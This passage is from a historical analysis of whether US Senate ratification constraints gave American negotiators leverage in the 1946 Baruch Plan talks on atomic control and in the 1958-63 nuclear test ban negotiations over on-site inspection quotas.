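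The consultants considered letting each country run its own atomic industry, with inspectors to check that nobody was building bombs. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, explains that they rejected this because most of the steps in producing atomic power are also steps toward a bomb. Inspectors would therefore have to follow uranium from the mine to the finished product and then judge what each government meant to do with it. The work would also bring large numbers of foreigners into every country, which the consultants thought would be "as obnoxious to Americans as to any others".

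The consultants proposed instead that an international authority take over the dangerous steps. It would mine the uranium, run the reactors that make plutonium, and do its own research to stay ahead of anyone trying to cheat. Countries could keep safer activities, such as small research reactors, under licence. Inspectors would no longer have to judge motives, because a government that opened its own uranium mine would be breaking the treaty whatever it planned to do with the ore. The consultants estimated that a government that seized one of the authority's plants would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat. Other countries could use that year to respond, if necessary by going to war.

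The report left open when the United States would hand over its plants and knowledge and stop making bombs, and how violators would be punished. Acheson's committee insisted on a section about the stages of the transition, and the consultants reluctantly wrote one in general terms. They feared that a detailed timetable would imply distrust of other countries. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a member of Acheson's committee, had told the consultants to leave punishment to the Security Council, and they did.

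### What Baruch changed

Baruch kept the international authority but weakened its claim to the mines. Mining executives had lobbied him against international ownership, and one of his deputies, a mining engineer, doubted that anyone could manage all the world's deposits. Baruch therefore spoke of the authority's "dominion" over raw materials, a word loose enough to allow licensed private mines. He also played down the consultants' hope of treating reactor fuel so that nobody could use it in a bomb. Wu notes that 25 years later nobody had shown this would work.

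Baruch's main addition was a system of penalties. The Australian foreign minister, Herbert Evatt, listed the offences in a cable home, *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*. The offences included possessing an atomic bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants, and running a dangerous project without a licence. Baruch thought the consultants had designed little more than a warning system, which might give only three months' warning.

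Baruch's proposal for penalties directly raised the issue of the veto. The Security Council then had eleven members and needed seven votes to act, but any of the five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could block enforcement alone. Baruch proposed removing this veto when the Council was punishing a violation of the atomic treaty, so that any seven votes could authorise any penalty, including war.

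The clause required a much larger concession from the Soviet Union than from the United States. Both would lose their veto, but the United States had many friends on the Council, while the Soviet Union could count on few votes besides its own and Poland's. American officials also thought that the Soviet Union or one of its allies was the most likely violator.

Baruch's delegation defended the clause in a memorandum that July, arguing that countries would be accepting the limit voluntarily and only for atomic energy. It also cited Article 51 of the UN Charter, which lets countries defend themselves against an armed attack without waiting for the Council, and suggested that the treaty could define "armed attack" to include some of the preparations for one. This second argument made the clause look less necessary, because if illegal bomb-making could count as an armed attack, other countries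 could respond to it whatever the Soviet Union did in the Council.

The Acheson and Lilienthal groups had unanimously opposed penalties before Baruch's speech, apparently because they thought them politically unworkable at the time. Lilienthal agreed that his plan was only a warning device, but he and Acheson argued that no plan could provide absolute security.

### What senators had asked for

Congress had been watching the administration's atomic diplomacy since the autumn of 1945, worried mainly that the president would give away information about the bomb. In October President Harry Truman assured Congress that international talks would not cover how to make the bomb. In December he promised to release no information until there were adequate safeguards, after repeated requests from Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a leading Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and other members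 of Congress.

Fewer people supported international control when pollsters mentioned "bomb secrets" in the question. Early in 1946, Americans learned that spies in Canada had passed atomic information to the Soviet Union. The Senate had meanwhile shown that it could hold up atomic legislation. It delayed a bill that Truman had urged Congress to pass, because some provisions seemed to leave the military with too much influence, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

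Senators also affected the American position on stages. Byrnes met the British and Soviet foreign ministers in Moscow in December 1945 to agree on a resolution setting up the UN commission. The Americans wanted the commission to proceed "by separate stages", and the Soviet side accepted this mainly in exchange for a close link between the commission and the Security Council. The link was a substantial gain for the Soviet Union because it brought the commission's work under a body where it had a veto. Wu's account of the trade includes no American warning about the Senate.

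The resolution said that the commission's *work* should proceed by stages, but Vandenberg wanted the new international authority itself to take over by stages. Admiral Turner later recalled in the State Department's *Notes of a Meeting Between the United States Delegation* (1946) that Vandenberg insisted on a clarification. Byrnes then clarified that the authority would come into being step by step, in a way that kept the security of the participating countries in balance.

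### Why Truman chose Baruch

Truman named Baruch as the American representative on March 18, 1946. Baruch had advised presidents of both parties and was one of the most trusted men in the country. Wu concludes that the administration apparently hoped he would give it more freedom to negotiate. Senators who suspected the State Department of being careless with the bomb might accept an agreement Baruch had made.

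Baruch first had to reassure the Foreign Relations Committee. He promised in writing that there would be no treaty and no disclosures without safeguards, and that the United States would enter no agreement of any kind without the consent of Congress. The chairman, Tom Connally, then pledged to have him confirmed without a hearing. The Constitution already required the Senate's approval for a treaty, but Baruch's promise also ruled out an executive agreement, which a president can make without a Senate vote. The assurance, as Wu quotes it, contains nothing about penalties or the veto.

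Baruch's standing with senators also gave him influence inside the administration. He resented the publication of the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which he thought would reduce him to a "messenger boy", and he was satisfied only after Truman and Byrnes assured him that his views would count. Resigning over penalties would probably have alarmed the senators Truman had chosen him to reassure.

Baruch wanted to extend the talks to all weapons and propose general disarmament, but he lost that argument. Byrnes called the idea "a serious mistake", and a member of the Senate's atomic energy committee told Baruch to "stick to his knitting". Baruch also kept pressing Byrnes on penalties, and Truman eventually approved both the penalties and the limit on the veto.

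Senators first saw the finished plan on June 12, two days before Baruch's speech, when he presented it to the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy in a closed meeting. According to the caption of a press photograph preserved by the Truman Library (1946), the senators assured him that Congress would support the plan. Wu says only that they appeared to welcome it. In either case, the committee could not guarantee 64 Senate votes for a treaty that had not yet been written.

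### The military chiefs and the Atomic Energy Act

Baruch had also written to seven senior officers on May 24 asking for advice. Military commanders can be ratifiers in Putnam's sense, and senators would have been reluctant to approve a treaty the chiefs opposed. General Carl Spaatz of the air forces supported penalties, while General Dwight Eisenhower and Admiral Chester Nimitz doubted that they would work or that other countries would accept them.

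Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, took the hardest line. In his reply, *The Chief of Staff to the Commander in Chief of the Army*, he told Baruch that only fear of punishment would make countries comply, and that a majority of the Security Council must be able to order it. He envisaged atomic retaliation against any country that used atomic bombs. Leahy also advised against any limit on American bomb production until inspection had been tested and found effective. He foresaw that other countries would be hard to persuade on the veto. Wu found that the officers' advice played no part in the discussions that settled the policy, so it cannot explain why Baruch demanded the clause.

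Congress created a firmer constraint in July, when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act put the American programme under a civilian commission and restricted information about weapons and bomb materials. It also barred the government from exchanging information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that "effective and enforceable international safeguards" against destructive uses existed. An American negotiator could no longer offer such information as a gesture of good faith. The act closely resembles Schelling's example of a statute that fixes the executive's position.

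The Act made it harder for the government to share information before a treaty, but it did not rule out Baruch's plan. If the Senate or Congress approved an international arrangement on atomic energy, its terms would take precedence over conflicting parts of the Act.

### Who heard about the Senate

If Baruch used the Senate as a bargaining tactic, he would presumably have told the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, that senators would reject a treaty without the veto clause. Wu describes no such conversation. Her study and the State Department's notes do include arguments about domestic approval, but these were mostly addressed to people other than Gromyko.

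| When | Who spoke, and to whom | Argument | What it supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1945 | American officials to the British | An executive agreement was not enough for active cooperation | Limiting help to Britain |
| Early 1946 | General Leslie Groves to Acheson's committee | Americans should know where they would stand if another country cheated | Detailed stages |
| Spring 1946 | Baruch within the American government | Americans should know how little a warning system was worth | Penalties |
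| June 14, 1946 | Baruch to the whole UN commission | Further disclosures would depend on ratification of the treaty | Keeping information secret for longer |
| August 22, 1946 | Baruch to American officers | Connally and Vandenberg were emphatic about stages | Transition by stages |

The exchange with Britain is the clearest case of Americans using the limits of presidential power against a foreign government's demand. Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had secretly agreed during the war to cooperate on atomic energy, and in 1944 they extended the agreement to the postwar period. When the British tried to renegotiate it in Washington in November 1945, the Americans replied that active collaboration needed more than an executive agreement, though they still promised "full and effective cooperation" in principle.

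In April 1946 Truman told the British that this phrase covered only basic science and not help with building plants, mainly because the UN Charter would not allow the two governments to keep such an agreement secret. The British and Canadians were unhappy. In early May Acheson reported in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman* (1946) that the British prime minister had urged his Canadian counterpart to take a strong position on the meaning of the phrase. The Atomic Energy Act then outlawed the help Britain wanted. By the British reading of the promise, Truman had broken it by choice before Congress made it impossible to keep. A British official who heard only about the Act could easily have mistaken his defection for an involuntary one.

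Baruch's remark about Connally and Vandenberg was true but hardly a bargaining move. He was talking to American generals and admirals, who already favoured stages, and he added that the idea was deeply embedded in the Acheson–Lilienthal report. Nobody at the meeting mentioned senators in connection with penalties.

Baruch's speech on June 14 was the closest he came to warning Gromyko about the Senate. He made further American disclosures depend on "effective ratification of the treaty", but that condition applied to every country that signed, and he did not predict how senators would vote. Acheson had made a similar point in March. He wrote in his published letter introducing the report that the decision on when to stop making bombs belonged to the American government "under its constitutional processes".

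Baruch's colleagues may have said more in private. The State Department's *United States policy at the United Nations* lists informal meetings that July and August with Canadian, French and Australian delegates, and the Americans might have told any of them that the Senate was difficult. But friendly governments did not need much persuading. In Britain, a writer in The Spectator (1946) thought the Americans had set an example by offering to give up their own rights, provided the new authority had freedom to act.

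### The Soviet reply

Gromyko answered on June 19 with a plan that reversed the order of steps in the American one. Countries would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy all existing bombs within three months. The commission would set up one committee on sharing scientific information and another on how to make countries comply. Each government would pass laws to punish its own violators, and the veto would remain. In July he said the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts".

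Besides the veto, Gromyko objected to the proposed inspections, which he said were incompatible with national sovereignty, and he later called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". The Soviet Union eventually agreed to periodic inspections of declared plants, but not to permanent inspectors, and its proposals included almost nothing on finding secret plants. Similar arguments about inspection came up again in the nuclear test ban talks.

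The two governments also disagreed about who should take the first risk. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would give up its bombs before anyone had agreed on controls, and Soviet representatives conceded that an agreement on controls might never follow. Truman wrote to Baruch in July that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that other countries could not arm. The bomb had become more important to American defence because the army was shrinking fast, having discharged nearly seven million soldiers by April 1946.

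Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have to open its territory and give up its atomic programme while the United States still had bombs. Baruch never specified when the United States would get rid of them. At the August 22 meeting, Admiral Turner pointed out that the United States had made "no definite commitment" to destroy its stock, and General Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, said that the transition would take at least five years.

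General George Kenney suggested that the Military Staff Committee, which reported to the Security Council, should decide when each condition for giving up the bombs had been met. One advantage he saw was that this would keep the veto. Ferdinand Eberstadt, one of Baruch's deputies, thought the suggestion very good. They were only discussing ideas in private, but the discussion shows that some Americans wanted to keep a veto over their own disarmament while asking the Soviet Union to give up its veto over punishment.

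### Did the Senate require the veto clause?

Senators limited what Baruch could offer. They insisted that the United States release no atomic information without safeguards, and Vandenberg made Byrnes clarify the policy on stages. Congress then wrote part of this position into law, where any foreign government could read it.

The evidence on the veto is much weaker. Truman approved the clause before Baruch showed the plan to the Senate's atomic energy committee on June 12, so that meeting cannot have produced it. Senators also made no written commitment like the later resolution on the Panama Canal.

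Most of what is known about Congress's attitude suggests that it favoured keeping the veto. When American officials were drafting the UN Charter, they looked for ways to let the Security Council overrule a permanent member, but the administration would not let other countries order American forces into action. Ruth Russell, whose history of UN security policy Wu quotes, adds that officials would never have expected Congress to give so much authority to an untried organisation. In 1948 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee again opposed removing the veto from decisions on the use of force, and observed that the veto had not yet blocked any enforcement action.

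The committee's position in 1948 does not prove what senators would have done two years earlier. They may have been willing to make an exception for atomic weapons, particularly one aimed mainly at the Soviet Union. Nobody asked them to vote on a plan without penalties, and some might have refused to give up the bomb in return for a plan that only warned of violations. The clause could therefore have made ratification easier even though senators had not demanded it.

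Bertrand Russell's claim fits the American position on stages better than it fits the veto. Congress insisted on safeguards before disclosure, and the Soviet Union rejected a plan that put controls before American disarmament. But Truman, Acheson's committee and the military wanted that order too, so a less demanding Senate would probably not have changed it.

### Baruch's own reasons

Baruch himself regarded penalties as essential to any agreement and argued for them against Acheson, Lilienthal and most of the government's technical advisers. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said that the fear weapons create had never stopped people from using them, and that a violation would have to be stopped or punished too quickly to allow a long debate. Wu suggests that he may have been making up for the loss of his broader disarmament proposal, though this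 is a guess about his motives.

There is little sign that Baruch used the Senate as cover. If senators had demanded the clause, he would have had an obvious argument to use on Byrnes, who controlled access to the president's foreign policy. In Wu's account, he relied instead on the weakness of the existing plan and on what the American public deserved to know. Her evidence on Byrnes shows only that he rejected general disarmament and needed to be persuaded about penalties, not that he separately defended the veto.

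Truman then took responsibility for the policy. On June 20, a reporter asked him whether his endorsement of Baruch's plan included its provision on the veto. He replied that it covered "all the provisions which are in it", according to the transcript at the Truman Library. By then any foreign government could see that the veto clause was the president's position, so claiming that the Senate had imposed it would not have been very convincing.

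### Would Soviet leaders have accepted any plan?

Even without the veto clause, the Soviet Union would still have objected to international ownership, permanent inspection and the order of disarmament. Some Americans expected these objections before Baruch had made any changes. According to a memorandum by John Hancock, Baruch's principal deputy, Oppenheimer told the delegation on April 5 that the Acheson–Lilienthal system was "entirely incompatible" with the Soviet one. He advised making an honourable proposal and finding out whether the Soviet Union was willing to cooperate.

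Soviet documents support this pessimism. According to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Joseph Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, paid careful attention to the Soviet position at the UN but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

The Soviet Union's alternative to an agreement was to build its own bomb. Soviet scientists had resumed nuclear research in 1944. Vannevar Bush and Conant, two scientific advisers to the American government, estimated in 1945 that the Soviet Union would need three or four years, and it tested its first bomb in 1949. Groves's five-year transition would have taken longer, so the American plan could have left the Soviet Union facing an American monopoly for longer than if the talks failed. Stalin did not know Groves's figure, but he could see that the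 Americans had offered no date.

The United States also thought it could live without an agreement. Groves believed the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb, and Byrnes thought the Russians knew little about atomic energy. In May 1946 Time reported that American officials saw the bomb as a restraint on Soviet power politics. If Groves had been right, the United States could have waited comfortably for better terms. Both governments therefore had reason to prefer no agreement to the other's plan, and a warning about the Senate would not have changed that.

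The Soviet Union might have accepted some form of control plan. Joseph Lieberman, in a 1970 history that Wu uses heavily, suggested that it might have accepted foreign inspectors if the United States had recognised Eastern Europe as a Soviet sphere of influence. Wu points out that nobody can prove or disprove this. In 1947 the Soviet Union also proposed that the control authority could take some decisions by majority vote. The former State Department official Bernhard Bechhoefer thought this could have moved the argument from the veto to the powers of the authority, a less sensitive subject. Wu blames Baruch for missing the opportunity, but Baruch had already resigned by then.

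Bechhoefer's broader criticism is more persuasive. He argues that the veto clause let the Soviet Union oppose the American plan "for the wrong reason". Gromyko could present himself as defending the UN Charter, when he might otherwise have had to explain why his government would not admit inspectors. The clause made a Soviet refusal easier to defend, but it probably did not prevent an agreement.

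### The vote of December 30, 1946

Hancock told the officers in August that the plan was the minimum needed for effective control and that Baruch's delegation did not intend to compromise on its basic principles. Eberstadt did not want even to consider an alternative, because he feared other countries would think the Americans had deliberately made the first plan unacceptable and were really trying to form an atomic alliance against the Soviet Union.

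Groves argued that the talks would be useful even if they failed. If the Americans were patient and gave the Soviet Union every chance to accept, a Soviet refusal would win the Americans the support of the world, and especially of their own scientists, for whatever they did next. So at home he was worried about the scientists, who had no vote on a treaty.

In November Acheson and Hancock discussed a less confrontational report to the Security Council. It would set out the points of agreement, the principles that the United States and its friends supported, and the position of the Soviet Union and Poland. Franklin Lindsay, a member of Baruch's staff, explained in a memorandum that all the members could have approved such a report without forcing the Soviet Union to oppose the American plan in public. That might have made it easier for Soviet leaders to change their minds later.

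The report the commission adopted on December 30 took the American side. Ten countries voted for it, none voted against, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report included Baruch's demand that no country have a veto over punishment, according to a newspaper dispatch by Peter Kihss (1946), now in the collection *1946: Creating the Postwar World*. Baruch left his post on January 4. In his *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, Truman (1947) called the result a tribute to the fairness of the American proposal.

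The ten votes had diplomatic value, but they are poor evidence that the Senate gave Baruch leverage. Most of the countries that supported him trusted the United States more than they trusted the Soviet Union. Wu adds that many were too exhausted by the war to build their own bombs and hoped to benefit from peaceful atomic energy. The Soviet Union, whose agreement mattered most, conceded nothing on the veto.

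Baruch's dealings with senators helped him at home. He won confirmation without a hearing, and the committee he briefed in June seemed ready to support the plan. This fit Putnam's advice to make ratification look certain, and it could have been valuable if there had been a treaty to ratify. But he had also promised the Foreign Relations Committee no disclosures without safeguards, which left him less to offer Gromyko.

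The Security Council could not agree on the report and sent the matter back to the commission in March 1947. By May 1948 the commission had admitted it was deadlocked. That summer the Soviet Union vetoed the Council's approval of the commission's reports. In the autumn the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan in a nonbinding resolution, by 40 votes to 6 with 4 abstentions. The Assembly suspended the commission's work in November 1949, about two months after the world learned that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb.

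## The number of inspections in the nuclear test ban talks

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a treaty to end all nuclear weapons tests. In 1963 they settled for a partial ban, which stopped tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allowed them underground. The talks on a full ban had stalled over how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. By early 1963 the American government was asking for seven visits, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would allow two or three.

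President John Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and Khrushchev needed the support of other Soviet leaders.

### Why a full ban seemed to need inspectors

An underground explosion shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does, so a distant instrument may record a tremor without showing what caused it. Scientists from both sides met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 to study the problem. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents, the scientists concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons (the force of 5,000 tons of TNT). Inspectors would have to visit the site to settle doubtful cases, but the scientists did not say clearly who would decide when a visit was necessary.

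American confidence in the network soon fell. Data from the last American tests of 1958 suggested that explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had thought, and the United States announced this in January 1959. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles expected the Soviet government to see the reversal as "a breach of faith". The new estimate was wrong because Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. Their work was so secret that no one found the error for several years.

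A second worry was that a government could muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a huge underground cavity. In theory, a 100-kiloton explosion might then look like one of half a kiloton. One adviser thought the difficulties of digging such a hole "almost insurmountable", but after a briefing in July 1959 President Dwight Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

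### How the dispute became a number

Soviet negotiators at first wanted a veto over each inspection, much as they had defended the veto against the Baruch Plan. In May 1959 Khrushchev suggested that the governments agree in advance on the number of inspections, so that nobody would have to vote on each one. He thought that "no large number" would be needed, because the mere possibility of an inspection would discourage cheating.

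An inspection quota can deter secret tests even though inspectors cannot check every suspicious tremor, because a government planning a test does not know which ones they will check. Arthur Dean, who led the American delegation in Geneva, used a rule of one inspection for every five unidentified tremors. Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, recalled that Soviet scientists had estimated no more than 60 such tremors a year, while American scientists thought there were many more. The rule therefore gave 12 inspections on the Soviet figure and up to 20 on the American one.

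Suppose there are 60 unidentified tremors in a year, and five of them are secret tests. Suppose also that inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test when they visit one.

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a particular test | Chance of catching at least one of the five |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 23% |
| 5 | 8% | 36% |
| 7 | 12% | 47% |
| 12 | 20% | 69% |

Intelligence reports could improve these odds by narrowing down where to look, but inspectors might visit the right place and still find nothing. In 1959 Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American delegation, thought an inspection had only a "very small" chance of success.

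Each extra inspection makes cheating somewhat riskier, but the treaty does not suddenly become safe at any particular number. Scientists could therefore tell Kennedy how much he would lose by accepting three inspections instead of seven, but whether that loss was acceptable was a political judgement, and senators would have a say in it.

### The offers from 1959 to 1963

American officials began by discussing 100 inspections a year in June 1959, and John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, suggested that even this would not be quite enough. By May 1960 they had settled on about 20.

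| Date | American and British position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| May 1959 | No number yet | A fixed number, but not a large one |
| Summer 1960 | About 20 a year | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| August 1962 | Number left open | None |
| November 1962 | 8 to 10 | None, or 2 to 3 (American accounts differ) |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 to 3 |
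| July 1963 | Inspections in principle | None |

The published diplomatic papers support most of these figures. According to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, the United States cut its figure to seven inspections in February 1963. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, gave the same number in a joint letter to Khrushchev, writing that they had moved "from about twenty down to seven" (Office of the Historian, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963). Time dates the first Soviet offer of three inspections to August 1960, but a CIA summary from that month puts it in July.

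A newspaper story from April 1963, Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, described a new Western proposal to set one total for inspections over seven years, believed to be 30, or slightly more than four a year. This figure is less certain, because Kennedy and Macmillan's letter raised the idea of a quota covering several years but gave no total.

When William Foster, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, met Soviet diplomats in New York in January 1963, his official position was eight to ten inspections, but Kennedy had allowed him to settle for five. The Soviet side showed no interest in any number above three. Kennedy also wanted to agree on how inspections would work, including who would choose the sites and how inspectors would reach them. The Soviet government wanted to fix the number first and thought the rest would be easy to settle.

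Each leader also thought he had made the larger concession. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, written on December 28, 1962, Kennedy (1963) pointed out that the United States had come down from between 12 and 20 inspections, and said he had hoped Khrushchev would move up from two or three. But Khrushchev had spent the past year refusing all inspections, so he saw accepting two or three as a concession. He replied on January 7 that he had taken "a serious step in your direction".

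### What Khrushchev heard about the Senate

Khrushchev had good reason to believe senators would insist on inspections. Conservative Republicans had demanded an ironclad system since Eisenhower's presidency. In September 1962 a U.S. Senate subcommittee questioned senior officials about the administration's test ban policy, and by the spring of 1963 conservatives in both parties were attacking its proposals as too weak.

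Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy on December 19, 1962, in a letter later published in the State Department Bulletin, that Kennedy and his representatives had told him they could not persuade the Senate to ratify a test ban without a minimum number of inspections. He said that if this was the only obstacle, he was ready to meet Kennedy halfway, and he offered two or three inspections.

Khrushchev gave the need for US Senate ratification as his reason for a concession, which is unusually direct evidence for the Schelling conjecture. It may not have been his only reason, because the Cuban missile crisis two months earlier had made both him and Kennedy more eager for an agreement. He was also returning to an old position, having offered three inspections in 1960.

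Khrushchev could not tell from the argument about the Senate how many inspections he would have to accept. If the inspections were meant to satisfy senators, a token number might be enough. He wrote in January that inspection was "not necessary" and that he had agreed to it only to remove the remaining differences. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Comprehensive Test Ban*, an official American history, likewise describes the offer as "a political concession".

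Kennedy then weakened the argument himself by telling Khrushchev that inspections were essential "not just because of the concern of our Congress" but because a reliable agreement depended on them. This meant that satisfying the Senate would not be enough. When American negotiators defended eight to ten inspections, they usually talked about earthquakes. Dean's account of his arguments, Foster's public statement in March 1963 and Kennedy and Macmillan's letter in April do not mention the Senate. The Americans had used the Senate to help explain why there must be inspections, but they justified the number on technical grounds that the Soviet government disputed.

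### Khrushchev's own constraint

The historian Lawrence Wittner writes in *Looking Back* that Khrushchev believed the Americans would accept between two and four inspections, and persuaded the rest of the Soviet leadership to agree to two or three. Khrushchev felt betrayed when Kennedy asked for more.

Much of the evidence comes through Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor and disarmament campaigner who carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev. He visited Moscow in December 1962, soon after Khrushchev had withdrawn Soviet missiles from Cuba. In *The improbable triumvirate Khrushchev, Kennedy, and Pope John*, Cousins (1971) recalled that the playwright Alexander Korneichuk, a friend of Khrushchev's, told him during the visit that some people in Moscow were reserving judgement on the withdrawal until Khrushchev could show specific agreements with the United States.

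Cousins also spoke to Georgy Zhukov, a Soviet journalist with access to Khrushchev. According to Secretary of State Dean Rusk's record of Cousins's account, Zhukov said that Khrushchev "has to have some results for his policy", and that Khrushchev had been convinced that three inspections and three automatic earthquake-recording stations would meet American requirements. Zhukov claimed that Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had told him that two or three inspections would be enough. Kennedy's rejection of the offer disturbed Soviet leaders, who felt "hoodwinked".

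Rusk's record is second-hand, and the timing is puzzling. Cousins was describing his December visit, but he met Khrushchev about two weeks before Kennedy wrote the letter rejecting two or three inspections. Zhukov may have meant an earlier American refusal, or Cousins may have mixed in something he heard later.

Khrushchev's difficulty was probably real, but he had partly created it by taking a particular number to his colleagues, which made it embarrassing to ask them for a higher one. Kennedy could not easily check whether the difficulty was real, because Soviet leaders did not debate or vote in public as senators did. In March 1963 Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he "would add not a single one".

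He also had his own objections to inspectors. He wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". In July he withdrew even the two or three inspections that his colleagues had accepted, so the limit they had set cannot fully explain his refusal.

### What Dean told Kuznetsov

Khrushchev said he got his number from Arthur Dean. In the autumn of 1962 Dean had met Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, in New York. Khrushchev wrote in December that Dean had offered between two and four inspections. Dean denied it, and Kennedy told Khrushchev that the only number Dean had mentioned was between eight and ten.

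The Office of the Historian's *Disto 1129 from Geneva, March 11* records the official American version, which Foster gave to the disarmament conference in Geneva on March 11, 1963. Foster said that on October 30, 1962, Dean spoke of "a small number" of inspections without giving a figure. On November 7, Kuznetsov read out a statement that still ruled out all inspections, and Dean replied that the United States might accept "something like eight to ten". A Soviet diplomat later checked the figure with Alexander Akalovsky, the American official who had accompanied Dean, and Akalovsky confirmed it.

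Dean had given Foster a different account two weeks earlier. He recalled answering "emphatically no" when Kuznetsov asked in October whether the United States could accept two or three inspections. At the November meeting, he said, Kuznetsov read a memorandum from Khrushchev that allowed at most two or three inspections by invitation. Dean found the wording so hedged that he could not tell whether inspectors would have a right to visit.

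Dean and Foster agreed on the American number but not on the Soviet one. If Dean remembered correctly, two or three inspections was a Soviet proposal he had already rejected twice, so Khrushchev had little reason to think it was American. If Foster was right, the Soviet government moved from no inspections to two or three only after hearing from Dean, which makes a misunderstanding easier to believe. The Soviet version changed too. Khrushchev wrote of two to four inspections, but Dean heard in February that Kuznetsov was saying three.

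A listener could have misunderstood Dean in several ways. Burr and Montford found no American record of the October conversation, and the phrase "a small number" is vague. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* adds that Dean suggested eight to ten inspections, of which only two had to be in areas without earthquakes. He had also said that such areas made up 90 percent of the Soviet Union, so a listener could have taken two to be the important number.

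Dean had already caused confusion in July 1962, when he reportedly said on arriving in Geneva that international monitoring stations inside the Soviet Union might not be necessary. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that Washington sent him a correction the same day. Soviet officials could reasonably have wondered whether his informal remarks showed where American policy was going.

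Foster told the conference that if there had been a misunderstanding, "we deeply regret it", but he insisted that Kennedy's December letter had left no doubt about the American number. Khrushchev remained angry, and in March he told the British ambassador that the scientists who wanted inspections were trying to "introduce spies into USSR". His suspicion had some basis. At a private White House meeting in January 1959, Eisenhower and his advisers had discussed the importance of getting "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union. Soviet police had also recently caught Oleg Penkovsky, an officer who was passing military secrets to the United States and Britain.

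Cousins returned to see Khrushchev in April and talked with him for six hours. By the end Khrushchev accepted that the dispute over numbers was "an honest misunderstanding", but he did not raise his offer and said the next move was up to Kennedy.

### Leaving out underground tests

Negotiators could avoid the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. Each country could monitor the atmosphere, outer space and the oceans from outside the other's territory, so a ban on tests there would need no inspectors. Khrushchev rejected Eisenhower's April 1959 proposal to ban atmospheric tests, as well as similar offers from Kennedy and Macmillan in 1961 and 1962. In November 1961 the Soviet government proposed its own partial ban, but with an indefinite halt to underground tests and no inspections to enforce that halt.

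On May 27, 1963, Senators Thomas Dodd and Hubert Humphrey introduced a resolution, with 32 co-sponsors, urging the administration to offer the Soviet Union a ban on tests in the atmosphere and under water. Humphrey was a leading supporter of a test ban, while Dodd had criticised the proposed full ban. The resolution was not binding, and its 34 sponsors were about half the number of senators needed to approve a treaty. But it gave Soviet leaders public evidence that a partial ban could win votes from senators who would oppose a full one.

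Kennedy called for a fresh start in a speech on June 10, and Khrushchev praised the speech warmly. On July 2 Khrushchev proposed a ban on tests everywhere except underground. His worsening quarrel with China gave him another reason to want a treaty. The American envoy, Averell Harriman, believed that Khrushchev wanted to isolate the Chinese, who were preparing to test a bomb.

Harriman and the British envoy, Lord Hailsham, met Khrushchev in Moscow on July 15. They raised a full ban first, but Khrushchev withdrew his earlier offer of two or three inspections. When they promised safeguards against spying, he said they were like a cat promising not to touch the bacon. The negotiators then turned to the partial ban and finished the text in ten days.

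The Senate had more influence on the treaty's withdrawal clause. The White House believed that senators would want a way out if, for example, China began testing. Harriman therefore asked for a clause allowing a country to withdraw if others set off nuclear explosions. Andrei Gromyko, now the Soviet foreign minister, would not accept a reference to explosions, and the two sides agreed on "extraordinary events" related to the subject of the treaty. In return, the United States gave up a clause that would have allowed peaceful nuclear explosions. The Soviet Union could accept the withdrawal clause without admitting any inspectors, and could also use it.

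### The Joint Chiefs and the Senate vote

Kennedy also had to win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services. They had no vote on the treaty, but administration officials believed it would fail if they testified against it, which made them ratifiers in practice.

More inspections would not have won the Joint Chiefs' support for a full ban. In April 1963 they argued that the United States could keep its lead in nuclear weapons only through "an energetic test program in all environments". They wanted to continue testing, while Kennedy and Khrushchev both said they wanted to stop. In Humphreys's model, a negotiator can lose from this sort of disagreement with a ratifier, and here it left Kennedy with less to offer. In June his advisers hesitated even to publish their latest draft of a full ban, because they feared a "head-on collision" with the chiefs before Congress.

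The partial ban was easier for the chiefs to accept. On August 12, a week after the three governments signed it, they concluded that its advantages outweighed its disadvantages, provided that the administration adopted four safeguards:

- an "aggressive" programme of underground tests
- continued support for the weapons laboratories
- readiness to resume atmospheric tests if necessary
- better monitoring of other countries' nuclear activities

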